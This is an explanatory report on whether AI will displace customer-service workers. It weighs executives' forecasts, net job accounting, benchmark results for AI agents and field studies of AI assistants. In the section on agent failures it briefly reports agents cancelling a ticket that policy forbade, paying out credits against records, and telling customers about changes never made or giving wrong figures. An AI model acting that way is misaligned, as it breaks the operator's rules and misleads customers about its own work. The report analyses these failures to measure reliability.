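# Will AI replace more jobs than it creates? Customer service, shared memory and the economics of displacement

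## The question, the customer-service case and the argument to be tested

Economists and technology executives disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will remove more jobs than it adds. The dispute is mostly about large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and the software that companies build on them. Some of that software can now talk with a customer, look up an order and issue a refund, tasks that fill much of a customer service worker's day. Forecasters therefore often name customer service as the first occupation likely to disappear.

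Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a much-repeated forecast of this kind in July 2025 at a conference held by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), a questioner from Deutsche Bank asked Altman to say more about future job losses and gains. He replied that some areas were "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the example. Calling a company used to mean a phone tree, four different people and a long wait on hold, he said, but now an AI answers at once, makes no mistakes and can do everything the company's own support staff could do.

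Altman gave no date or number of jobs for this. In the same answer, he was far more optimistic about work in general. He thought the economy was badly short of labour, and he expected programmers to prosper while producing ten times as much as before, because the world might want a hundred or a thousand times more software.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is more optimistic. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026), he called the idea that AI could destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense" and said that automating tasks was "increasing the amount of jobs that the world needs". He gave the example of radiology, where he believes software that reads scans raises demand for radiologists by leaving time for more patients.

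Industry forecasts have also shifted. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, perhaps within one, and that unemployment could reach 20%. He has since backed away from that forecast, according to Fortune (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reported that Altman was "delighted to be wrong" about how many such jobs would have gone by May 2026, though the risk "still may" come. That same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke of a "real possibility" that AI will displace labour on a very large scale, in a speech that Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted with Altman's remarks. All four of these people sell AI or the chips it runs on, and their forecasts are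 hard to compare because they measure different things.

### What has to be counted

Jobs begin and end all the time, with or without AI. In July 2026, US employers hired 5.1 million people, while 5.1 million quit, retired or lost their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Layoffs and discharges accounted for 1.7 million of those departures. These are gross flows, and the net change, hires minus departures, was close to zero.

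Many of the alarming figures about AI are gross figures. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that the spread of AI could displace about 15 million US workers over a decade, or 9% of the workforce, Fortune reports. That number leaves out the jobs those workers would move into and the jobs AI might create. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to 125,000 people a month, on top of the 1.7 million whom employers already let go in an ordinary month. The loss could be serious for the people concerned, but the estimate doesn't show whether the economy would end up with more jobs or fewer. Answering that requires the net job effect, which is the number of jobs added minus the number removed for a stated group of workers over a stated period.

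The answer depends heavily on which workers are counted and over what period. In an invented country of 1,000 workers, 100 work in customer service. Over five years, AI takes over enough of their work for employers to cut 40 of those jobs. Economists call this fall in demand for labour the displacement effect. Service is now cheaper, so some firms offer telephone support for the first time, which creates 10 jobs. Customers spend what they save on other things, which adds 25 jobs in restaurants, building and care. Both gains are part of the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when lower costs lead to more output. Another 15 people find work at tasks that did not exist before, such as checking what the AI told customers. This is the reinstatement effect.

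| Change over five years | Customer service | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −40 | −40 |
| Productivity effect, new telephone support | +10 | +10 |
| Productivity effect, spending elsewhere | 0 | +25 |
| Reinstatement effect | 0 | +15 |
| Net job effect | −30 | +10 |

One newspaper could report that AI had eliminated 40% of customer-service posts, another that the occupation had shrunk by 30%, and a third that AI had added jobs, and all three would be right. If the cuts came in the first two years and the gains in the last three, a count at the end of year two would show a loss of 40 jobs across the whole economy. The net gain would also become a loss of five jobs if spending elsewhere created 10 jobs instead of 25, even if nothing about customer service changed. The size of the productivity effect depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage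 rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Altman's remark about programmers is a claim that this elasticity is very high for software.

Official projections for the United States show the same split between one occupation and total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects 141,800 fewer customer service representatives in 2035 than in 2025, a fall of 5.3%, while total employment rises by 5.9 million. Total employment also grows with the population and for many other reasons, so the second figure does not measure AI's contribution. Isolating AI's effect requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without AI.

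By that comparison, automation can have a negative effect on employment even in an occupation that is growing. The research firm Cavell expects the number of contact-centre staff worldwide to rise by 1.5 million, from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, CX Today reports. Cavell also expects automation to prevent a further 1.9 million jobs from being created.

Tasks also need to be distinguished from jobs, because a job is a bundle of tasks and software takes over tasks. Suppose looking up orders fills a third of a working day and AI now does it. The employer can cut a third of the staff, keep them all and answer the phone sooner, or give them work that nobody had time for. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons why an occupation may survive the automation of many of its tasks: customers may want a person, an institution may need somebody who is accountable,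 or lower costs may raise demand enough that employment grows. Huang's forecast depends on this difference between tasks and jobs.

Researchers use "exposure" to mean an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now places customer service representatives in its highest exposure group, with 205 other occupations. TechInformed explains that the ranking shows where AI can help with or complete more tasks than in other occupations, not which jobs will disappear.

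### The representative's job

In the official US definition, a customer service representative gives "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries" about products and services, and may also settle general complaints. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes people whose main work is sales, installation, repair or technical support. This report uses "representative" for any person whose job is to handle customers' enquiries. The industry usually says "agent", which now also means a kind of software.

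Most representatives work in contact centres, which used to be call centres and now take enquiries by chat, email and text message as well as by phone. Each enquiry is called a contact. Typically, queueing software passes a customer to a free representative, who checks the customer's identity, opens the account and tries to find out what has gone wrong, which may not be what the customer says. The representative then looks up the company's rule for such cases, explains it or acts on it, perhaps by changing an address or approving a refund, and writes a note for whoever picks up the account next. The contact's handling time is the time the representative spends working on it, including writing the note.

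Contact centres commonly sort this work into tiers by difficulty. The lowest tier covers password resets, account balances and appointments, which an analyst in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI* calls "the easy stuff". In the next tier, the representative has to work out what the problem is. For example, a customer may report a broken refrigerator that actually works but arrived without its freezer flap. The tier above that includes disputes in which the records conflict, the rules do not fit, or the customer wants an exception that the representative has no authority to grant. Representatives pass many of these disputes to a supervisor or a more experienced colleague. A reset may take two minutes, while a disputed bill may take several calls over a week, so counting contacts is a poor way to measure the work involved.

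Customer service representative is one of the ten largest occupations in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). It had 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, about one in every 64, even after the number of representatives on employers' payrolls fell 4.8% in a year, the Daily Herald reported. Median pay was $44,770 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Representatives typically enter with a high school diploma and train on the job, according to the bureau's *Customer Service Representatives*.

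Cavell's 15.3 million is a worldwide estimate for a group that overlaps with the American occupation but does not exactly match it. Many of these people serve customers in other countries. The Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced telephone work, had about 1.9 million outsourcing workers at the end of 2025, including people in other kinds of office work, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026).

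Customer-service representatives leave their jobs quickly. Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?* cites a survey by the International Customer Management Institute, a trade body, in which more than four in ten organisations reported annual turnover above 50%. Official figures are much lower because they exclude moves between employers within the occupation, which employers count as turnover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* defines openings as the net change in jobs plus the number of people who leave the occupation. In an earlier projection, for 2022 to 2032, the bureau expected about 373,400 openings a year for representatives even though the occupation would shrink by 5%. More people than that would therefore have to leave the occupation each year, or at least 13% of the 2.86 million representatives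 on employers' payrolls in May 2023.

These departures matter when counting job losses. Because so many people leave the occupation every year, employers can shrink it by 5% in a decade without dismissing anyone, simply by leaving some posts empty. There would then be fewer jobs, even though nobody had lost one to AI in the ordinary sense.

### The systems-engineering argument

Companies use AI in customer service in two main ways. An AI agent is software built on a language model that talks to the customer and acts in the company's systems by itself. An AI assistant suggests replies or solutions to a representative, who decides what to send. Altman was talking about AI agents, and the argument below is about them too.

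No single text states the whole argument. It is reconstructed here from claims that engineers, executives and commentators usually make separately. "Systems-engineering argument" is a convenient name for it because it starts from the premise that customer service is a system whose faults engineers can find and repair. Its strongest form has seven steps.

1. A contact is a process with a checkable outcome. The customer wants something fairly definite, and the company can find out afterwards whether the customer got it. The measure that counts is resolution: the customer's problem is solved, which companies usually check by seeing whether the customer returns with the same one. Containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, is easier to measure but also includes customers who gave up.
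2. The failures of AI are defects that people can log and fix. A wrong answer about refunds has a cause, such as an outdated document or a missing permission, and an engineer who finds the cause can remove it, as with a fault in any other software.
3. Shared memory applies each lesson to all later contacts. A shared memory is a store of lessons from many interactions that every copy of an AI agent can use, an advantage of which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given one version. Representatives learn separately, mostly from their own contacts, and take what they know with them when they leave.
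4. Quality therefore reaches the human level. As long as repairs outpace new faults, the rate of failure keeps falling until it is no higher than that of the representatives.
5. Employers then substitute AI for representatives, because it is cheaper. A company that gets the same result for less money has little reason to go on paying more, and its competitors will not wait.
6. Other office work has the same structure. In bookkeeping or insurance claims, too, a request comes in, somebody consults records and rules, and the result is open to checking. What worked in customer service will work there.
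7. New jobs are too few to make up the loss, or AI does them too. Earlier machines left people free to move to tasks that the machines could not do. An AI that learns new tasks as readily as old ones would follow them there.

Step 3 is easy to misread because "memory" has several meanings in this industry. Customer memory is a store of facts about one customer, such as a delivery address or last month's complaint, that the software uses only when serving that customer. It makes the conversation smoother, but the system learns nothing from it about other customers. Continual learning means that a model improves from its own work after a company deploys it. A shared memory can be simpler than that. It can be a file of lessons, kept outside an unchanged model, that every copy of the AI agent reads before it answers.

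Some steps also matter more than others. Representatives could lose their jobs even if step 4 fails and AI service never matches human quality, because an employer may accept worse service if it is cheap enough. A person can also accept the first five steps and still expect more jobs overall. Altman's answer in 2025 was roughly this. He expected AI to take over customer support, but he also expected patients to keep wanting a human doctor and demand for software to grow faster than programmers' productivity. The conclusion that the whole economy will be short of jobs depends on steps 6 and 7, and neither is about customer service.

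## How an AI agent handles a customer contact, and where it fails

The systems-engineering argument begins with the claims that a company can check how a single contact turned out and that an engineer can find the cause when it goes wrong. Knowing what the software does between the customer's first and last messages helps in judging either claim.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. On each turn, the model receives the company's instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the conversation so far. It then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, a structured command such as "look up this booking". Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn.

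### A refund, step by step

Suppose an airline has moved a flight from the morning to the evening, and a passenger asks for a refund. She paid $400, $100 of it with a gift card. Suppose also that the airline's policy allows a full refund when a flight moves by more than three hours, unless the passenger has already accepted the new time. The money goes back to whatever she paid with.

The AI agent first finds the passenger's record using the name and booking code she gives. This is harder by phone. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three voice systems on simulated calls and found that identifying the caller was the main bottleneck. The systems got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they could do nothing else without the right record.

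The AI agent then has to work out what she wants. She may say only that the new time doesn't suit her, which could mean she wants a refund or a different flight. This step should produce a definite goal, and the typical error is to settle on one too soon. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) attributed about 23% of failures in a simulated bank to unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching. In one task, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards.

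Once the AI agent has the customer's goal and booking, it can search the company's documents for the rule that applies. It might find the three-hour rule on one page and miss the exception on another. It can also fail after finding the right pages. When Shi and colleagues gave the models every document that a task required, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

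The AI agent usually has to ask the customer something before it can apply the rule. Here it needs to know whether the passenger has accepted the new time, and it should check her answer against the booking record. The typical error at this step is to believe the customer without checking, which accounted for about 4% of the failures in the simulated bank. In one task, the bank's system had just shown that a disputed payment was still under review when the customer said that all the disputes had gone through. Many AI agents paid out the credits anyway.

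The AI agent now makes its first changes. It sends the booking system a cancellation and two refunds, $300 to the card and $100 to the gift card, and gets back a changed record or an error message. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong actions into invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools. For the passenger, an invented fact could mean a refund to a card she doesn't own, a broken rule could mean a refund after she had accepted the new flight, and a wrong tool could mean a rebooking when she wanted her money. An agent can also take actions in the wrong order. In the simulated bank, a pending dispute blocks any increase in a credit limit, yet many AI agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them.

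Some of the errors AI agents make in tests are crude. In one run on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, looked up a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, then cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it correctly refused. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

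After making the change, the AI agent turns the system's response into a confirmation message for the customer. It fails at this step when the message doesn't match the record. One of the voice systems told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having sent any command. In another of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o mini downgraded five bookings correctly but told the customer that this had saved $14,965, when the right figure was $23,553.

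Finally, the AI agent closes the contact or hands it to a representative, ideally with a summary. It can close too early or carry on when it should stop. In one test, an agent sent the same rejected payment dozens of times, until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. To hand over well, the agent must recognise a likely failure before the customer has to point it out.

### Tests with simulated customers

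Many of these examples come from tau-bench and its successors. Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service, released the original test in June 2024. In each task, one language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, while the model under test has a policy to follow, a set of tools and a fictional company's database.

The score depends mainly on the final state of the database. In OpenRouter's version of the airline test, a program runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's copy matches it. The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed to hear, such as a total. Both checks must succeed, and there is no partial credit.

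The first version covered shops and airlines. The second, tau2-bench, added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, just as customers in real technical support have to change the settings on their own phones. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when AI agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves. The third, tau3-bench, added phone calls and the simulated bank. The bank has 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so an AI agent that doesn't find the right page can't use them. Scoring is still mechanical, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that 96 of the 97 banking tasks need no AI judge.

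| Test | Earlier score | Newest leading score |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, customer also has tools | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2) |
| Airline | 53% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, tested to November 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Phone calls | 30% (gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026) |

The earlier telecom and airline scores come from Ray and colleagues, and the earlier banking score comes from Shi and colleagues. The newest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Sierra published both phone scores. These groups did not all use the same simulated customers, so the comparisons are rough, but the gains in telecom and banking are too large for this difference to explain.

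The airline scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored slightly higher than the newer Claude Fable 5.1 (79.2%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (78.7%), which may mean that the test no longer separates the best models. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the tests into Japanese and corrected some of the tasks. The earlier Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks in that version, so some of the failures in OpenRouter's results probably result from how the test is set up. OpenRouter acknowledges that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation early or reveals its hidden instructions.

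The best banking score has doubled in 2026. In an intermediate report, Sierra put the remaining gap at about 63 points, implying a best score of about 37%. This progress supports the prediction that quality will keep rising. It doesn't show that quality rises the way the systems-engineering argument describes, because the scores compare successive models rather than one company's system before and after repairs.

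AI agents have also improved quickly at handling phone calls, though they still do worse than in text, where the best models score about 85% on the same tasks. Ray and colleagues found that accents alone lowered success on the retail tasks by an average of 10 points, and by 18 points for one of the three systems. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) moved the tests from English into five languages used in Southeast Asia. Average success for three models fell from 62% to 51% when the conversation, tools, policies and records were all in the new language, and to 45% in Thai.

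### Faults in the tests

The tests have had serious faults, some of which make AI agents look worse than they are. Researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the reference solutions. Sierra has since made corrections, but Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In one kind of faulty task, the customer has several payment cards and no instructions about which to use, so an AI agent can match the reference solution only by luck. After Yano and colleagues repaired six airline tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks rose from 28% to 78%.

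Other faults make AI agents look better than they are. The scoring program treated an empty reply as a technical problem, retried up to three times and then left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way. When Yano and colleagues counted its empty replies as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models' scores.

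An AI agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. If the right response is to refuse a cancellation, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never helped any customer would pass, as OpenRouter points out. Kapoor and colleagues also found that one agent's instructions contained examples taken from the test. They removed that agent's results from their leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, in December 2025.

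The faulty tasks probably make the best models look somewhat less capable than they are, and a small model's high score may mean very little. The near-perfect telecom scores seem to be real, since Claude Fable 5 reached 99.4% on the Japanese telecom tasks, where empty replies count as failures.

### The same request, many times over

An airline gets the same kind of refund request thousands of times, so it matters whether an AI agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If the AI agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts at that task succeed is p^k.

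Two AI agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. In the table below, the first agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The second succeeds every time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts (k) | 90% on every task | 100% on half, 80% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
| 8 | 43% | 58% |

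The second AI agent does better at k = 8 because its failures are concentrated. It scores (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2 ≈ 0.58, while the first scores 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

When failures are concentrated in one kind of task, a company can also more easily send the risky contacts to people. In 1,000 contacts, split evenly between the two kinds of task, each AI agent will fail about 100 customers. If the second agent's difficult contacts are recognisable, perhaps because they all involve gift cards, the company can send those 500 to representatives and let the agent handle the rest without a failure. The first agent is equally likely to fail on any contact, so sending any 500 to representatives still leaves about 50 failures among the others.

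The banking results suggest that real failures are fairly concentrated. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 24.7% of single attempts and on all four attempts 13.4% of the time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded on all four only 0.4% of the time, so it must have solved a minority of the tasks quite dependably. A company can make use of this only if it can tell in advance which tasks those are.

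Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked into this as part of a broader study. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks without known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, changed data formats and had each model rate its confidence in its own work. From this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

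- Consistency means getting the same outcome, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when the task is repeated.
- Robustness means doing as well as before when the wording, the tools or the data formats change.
- Predictability means that a model's confidence matches its success.
- Safety means breaking few rules, and doing little harm when it does break one.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. A model that succeeds on a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

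Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most models performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models' confidence ratings generally separated successes from failures better on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, and a good handover depends on that separation. The latest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

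The test covers a small set of airline tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already a generation behind. Its results are still evidence against assuming that reliability rises as fast as the average score. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the level of reliability needed depends on whether a person checks the work. Software that fails unpredictably on one task in ten might be useful as an assistant whose work is checked, but unacceptable as an agent acting on its own.

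### Complaints

Unlike a refund amount, the response to a complaint about a ruined holiday may have no single right answer. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a test for such cases. Its 2,500 scenarios are based on public complaints to companies on the social network X and cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The simulated customer reveals details gradually, and how much it reveals depends on what the AI agent says. GPT-5 then gives separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how the agent treated the customer, how it went about solving the problem, and how fair the remedy was.

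Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 3.65 across the five industries, GPT-5 averaged 3.58, and GPT-4o mini came last with 2.43. Customers agreed to GPT-5's proposed solution more than 94% of the time in every industry, so their agreement was a poor measure of how well it had handled the complaint.

Some models offered compensation too soon. Qwen3-32B offered it in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so within its first two replies in 79% of them. Most models offered more for more serious complaints, so they could apparently tell these from minor ones. But they were bad at asking questions, and their ratings rose when the researchers gave them the full story at the start.

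Some of these failures can be fixed, as the systems-engineering argument predicts. In one experiment, a written procedure raised GPT-5's rating from 3.45 to 3.92, and extra training raised a small model's rating (Qwen3-8B) from 2.95 to 3.58. But when GPT-5 received examples of earlier cases along with the procedure, its rating was only 3.58, which fits poorly with the idea that the benefits of stored lessons simply add up.

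ServiceBench leaves out company systems and detailed policies, and most of the models it tested are well behind those of late 2026. GPT-5 was also both one of the models tested and the main judge, although the researchers checked its ratings against those of other models and of people.

### From test scores to live service

These scores don't measure how many real customers an AI agent would help. Ray and colleagues describe their simulated customers as more patient than real ones, with perfect memories, and Shi and colleagues' simulated customers don't use slang or muddled grammar. But the banking tasks are much harder than a typical request for an account balance. An AI agent that completes half of them could resolve well over half of a real bank's contacts, or fewer if the bank's customers are hard to understand.

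Live results are also harder to check. The tests compare the final state of the database with a correct version written in advance, which doesn't exist in live service. If an AI agent tells the passenger that her refund is on its way without calling the booking system, a test will record a failure at once. In live service, the airline may count the contact as resolved without a representative and discover the mistake only when she comes back.

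This is why containment and resolution can differ so much. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company, and its AI agent ends 700 of those contacts without a representative. Of those 700 customers, 450 get what they need, 150 return within a week with the same problem, and 100 give up. Containment is 70%, but the AI agent has resolved only 45% of the contacts. If the company assumes that every customer who doesn't return is satisfied, it will report 55%. If it also leaves out the 300 contacts that went to representatives, it can report 79%.

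A live resolution rate therefore means little unless we know which contacts it includes, how long the company waited for customers to return, and whether anybody asked those who didn't return if their issue was resolved. Ray and colleagues cite a March 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. That figure also depends heavily on which issues count as common and what counts as resolved.

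Testing the claim that AI will reach the human level also requires a human score. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that ServiceBench has none. Shi and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each banking task was solvable, but that check doesn't measure how often a representative with a queue of callers would solve it. Human representatives also misread policies and send refunds to the wrong card. An AI agent that completes 80% of a set of tasks could be well below or already above their standard, and a company can find out only by giving the agent and its representatives the same contacts and checking the results in the same way.

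## What AI assistants do to the work of representatives

Researchers have come close to such a comparison for AI assistants, which only advise representatives, by measuring thousands of representatives handling real contacts with and without one. The results also bear on shared memory, because these assistants were trained on the recorded work of many representatives and gave each of them advice based on it. They are an early, measured case of pooling what a workforce knows.

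### Learning from past chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final journal version 2025) followed 5,172 representatives at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat.

The assistant's developer started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and trained it further on past chats. Each chat had labels for details such as whether the representative had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers, then trained the model again to favour replies that were sympathetic and pointed to the right technical documents.

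Good representatives know a lot that nobody has written down. The best ones tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. Managers at this company could teach such habits in weekly coaching sessions, but they had time to review only a small fraction of the chats, and they often just told people to work faster. A model can learn these habits from thousands of examples without anyone describing them.

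During a live chat, the assistant showed the representative, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The representative could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too few past chats to learn from.

This pooling is more limited than a shared memory for AI agents, because new lessons reached the representatives only when the developer updated the model, and a person still judged each suggestion before a customer saw it.

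### Measuring the effect

The company could not give everybody the assistant at once because only two of the developer's employees ran the three-hour training sessions and the budget limited the number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

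These delays made a comparison possible. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November, and the number of problems she solves per hour rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Ben, who is still waiting for it, goes from 2.0 to 2.2 because November's questions are easier. Subtracting Ben's gain from Ana's leaves 0.3, which is the estimated effect of the assistant. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to everyone at once with the equation

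y_it = α_i + δ_t + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems that representative i solves per hour in month t. α_i captures lasting differences between people, δ_t captures whatever affects everyone in a given month, and X_it accounts for time in the job. AI_it is 1 if the representative has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the assistant's effect. ε_it is unexplained variation.

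The method works only if Ana and Ben would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Managers chose who went first, and they tended to choose stronger representatives. Those who eventually got the assistant were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never did. Allowing for these differences reduced the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A randomised trial before the main introduction gave similar results, but only about 50 people took part, and the researchers had no data identifying its control group.

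Brynjolfsson and colleagues' final estimate is that representatives with an AI assistant solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. An earlier draft put the average gain at 14%. Almost all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43, and representatives handled 0.37 more of them an hour, partly by working on several at once. They had been solving 82% of chats, and at that rate 0.37 more chats an hour yields 0.30 more solved problems. Neither the resolution rate nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

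### Who gained, and on which problems

The least skilled fifth of representatives solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Representatives in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's service saw no increase.

The assistant also helped new representatives learn the job faster. They solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first, and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

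The type of problem mattered less. Half of all chats were about payroll, taxes or account access, and the assistant made these about 10% shorter. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14% and on the rarest by 11%. Moderately rare topics probably gained most because the assistant's training data included plenty of cases that an individual representative had not seen, whereas even a novice can reset a password and the data had too few examples of the rarest problems for the assistant to help much.

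Some of the benefit seems to last when the assistant is unavailable. During software failures, representatives who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This suggests that the first group had learned something, although failures were rare and the data for those periods cover only how long a chat took, not whether the problem was solved.

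### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a cleaner design because Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly chose who got the assistant. The experiment covered 5,940 representatives with less than a year's service on its shopping site Taobao. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them for four weeks in January and February 2024, while the other 3,045 worked as before. Both groups handled refunds, returns and similar matters that a chatbot had failed to settle. Chats lasted about eight minutes, and representatives often had two or three open at once. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested a diagnosis and a solution early in the chat.

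Representatives with access to the assistant adopted a suggestion in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of them never did. The effect of having access is therefore different from the effect of using the assistant. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because newer and lower-rated representatives used it more. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't is fair, but it understates the effect of use because it includes chats in which nobody used a suggestion.

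Ni and colleagues got round this by dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access caused. Access raised average customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats with an adopted suggestion by 0.228, so the effect of use is 0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.184 points. This is the estimated change in ratings if representatives went from never using suggestions to using one in every chat, and it applies to those who used the assistant because they were given it. The estimate assumes that access makes no difference to representatives who ignore the assistant. The evidence supports this, since the results of those who never used it did not change significantly.

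| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no significant change | no significant change |

Customers were happier but just as likely to come back with the same problem, which they did after about 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that representatives may offer only the remedies Alibaba's rules allow, which the assistant did not change. It could make the conversation quicker and more pleasant, but it couldn't authorise a refund that the rules excluded. A company that judged the assistant by ratings alone would wrongly think it was solving more problems.

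### Losses among the best

The averages combine very different effects on different representatives. Ni and colleagues ranked representatives by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. In the lowest fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. In the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points.

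Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way top performers worked. When these representatives used it, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from the chat, attending to other customers, though this increase is only weakly significant. Their replies in the later stages of the chat became 17% to 19% slower, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The researchers found little evidence for four other explanations: harder cases or worse suggestions, too much trust in bad suggestions, time lost deciding whether to use them, and a heavier workload. They present disruption as a plausible but unproven cause.

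Luck may also explain part of the pattern. Each representative had received only about 37 ratings when the researchers ranked them, and individual ratings vary so much that chance could move a person's average by 0.3 points. Some people in the top fifth had probably had a lucky month, and their ratings would have fallen without any assistant, while the ratings of unlucky people in the bottom fifth would have risen. Comparing each fifth with its own control group would remove this effect. But the published regressions list only daily changes common to all representatives, with no separate trend for each fifth, so they may overstate the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top.

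Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results for this problem and found no strong sign of it. It doesn't affect their findings on length of service, because a person's start date doesn't depend on a lucky month. The evidence that assistants help newcomers most is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm the best representatives.

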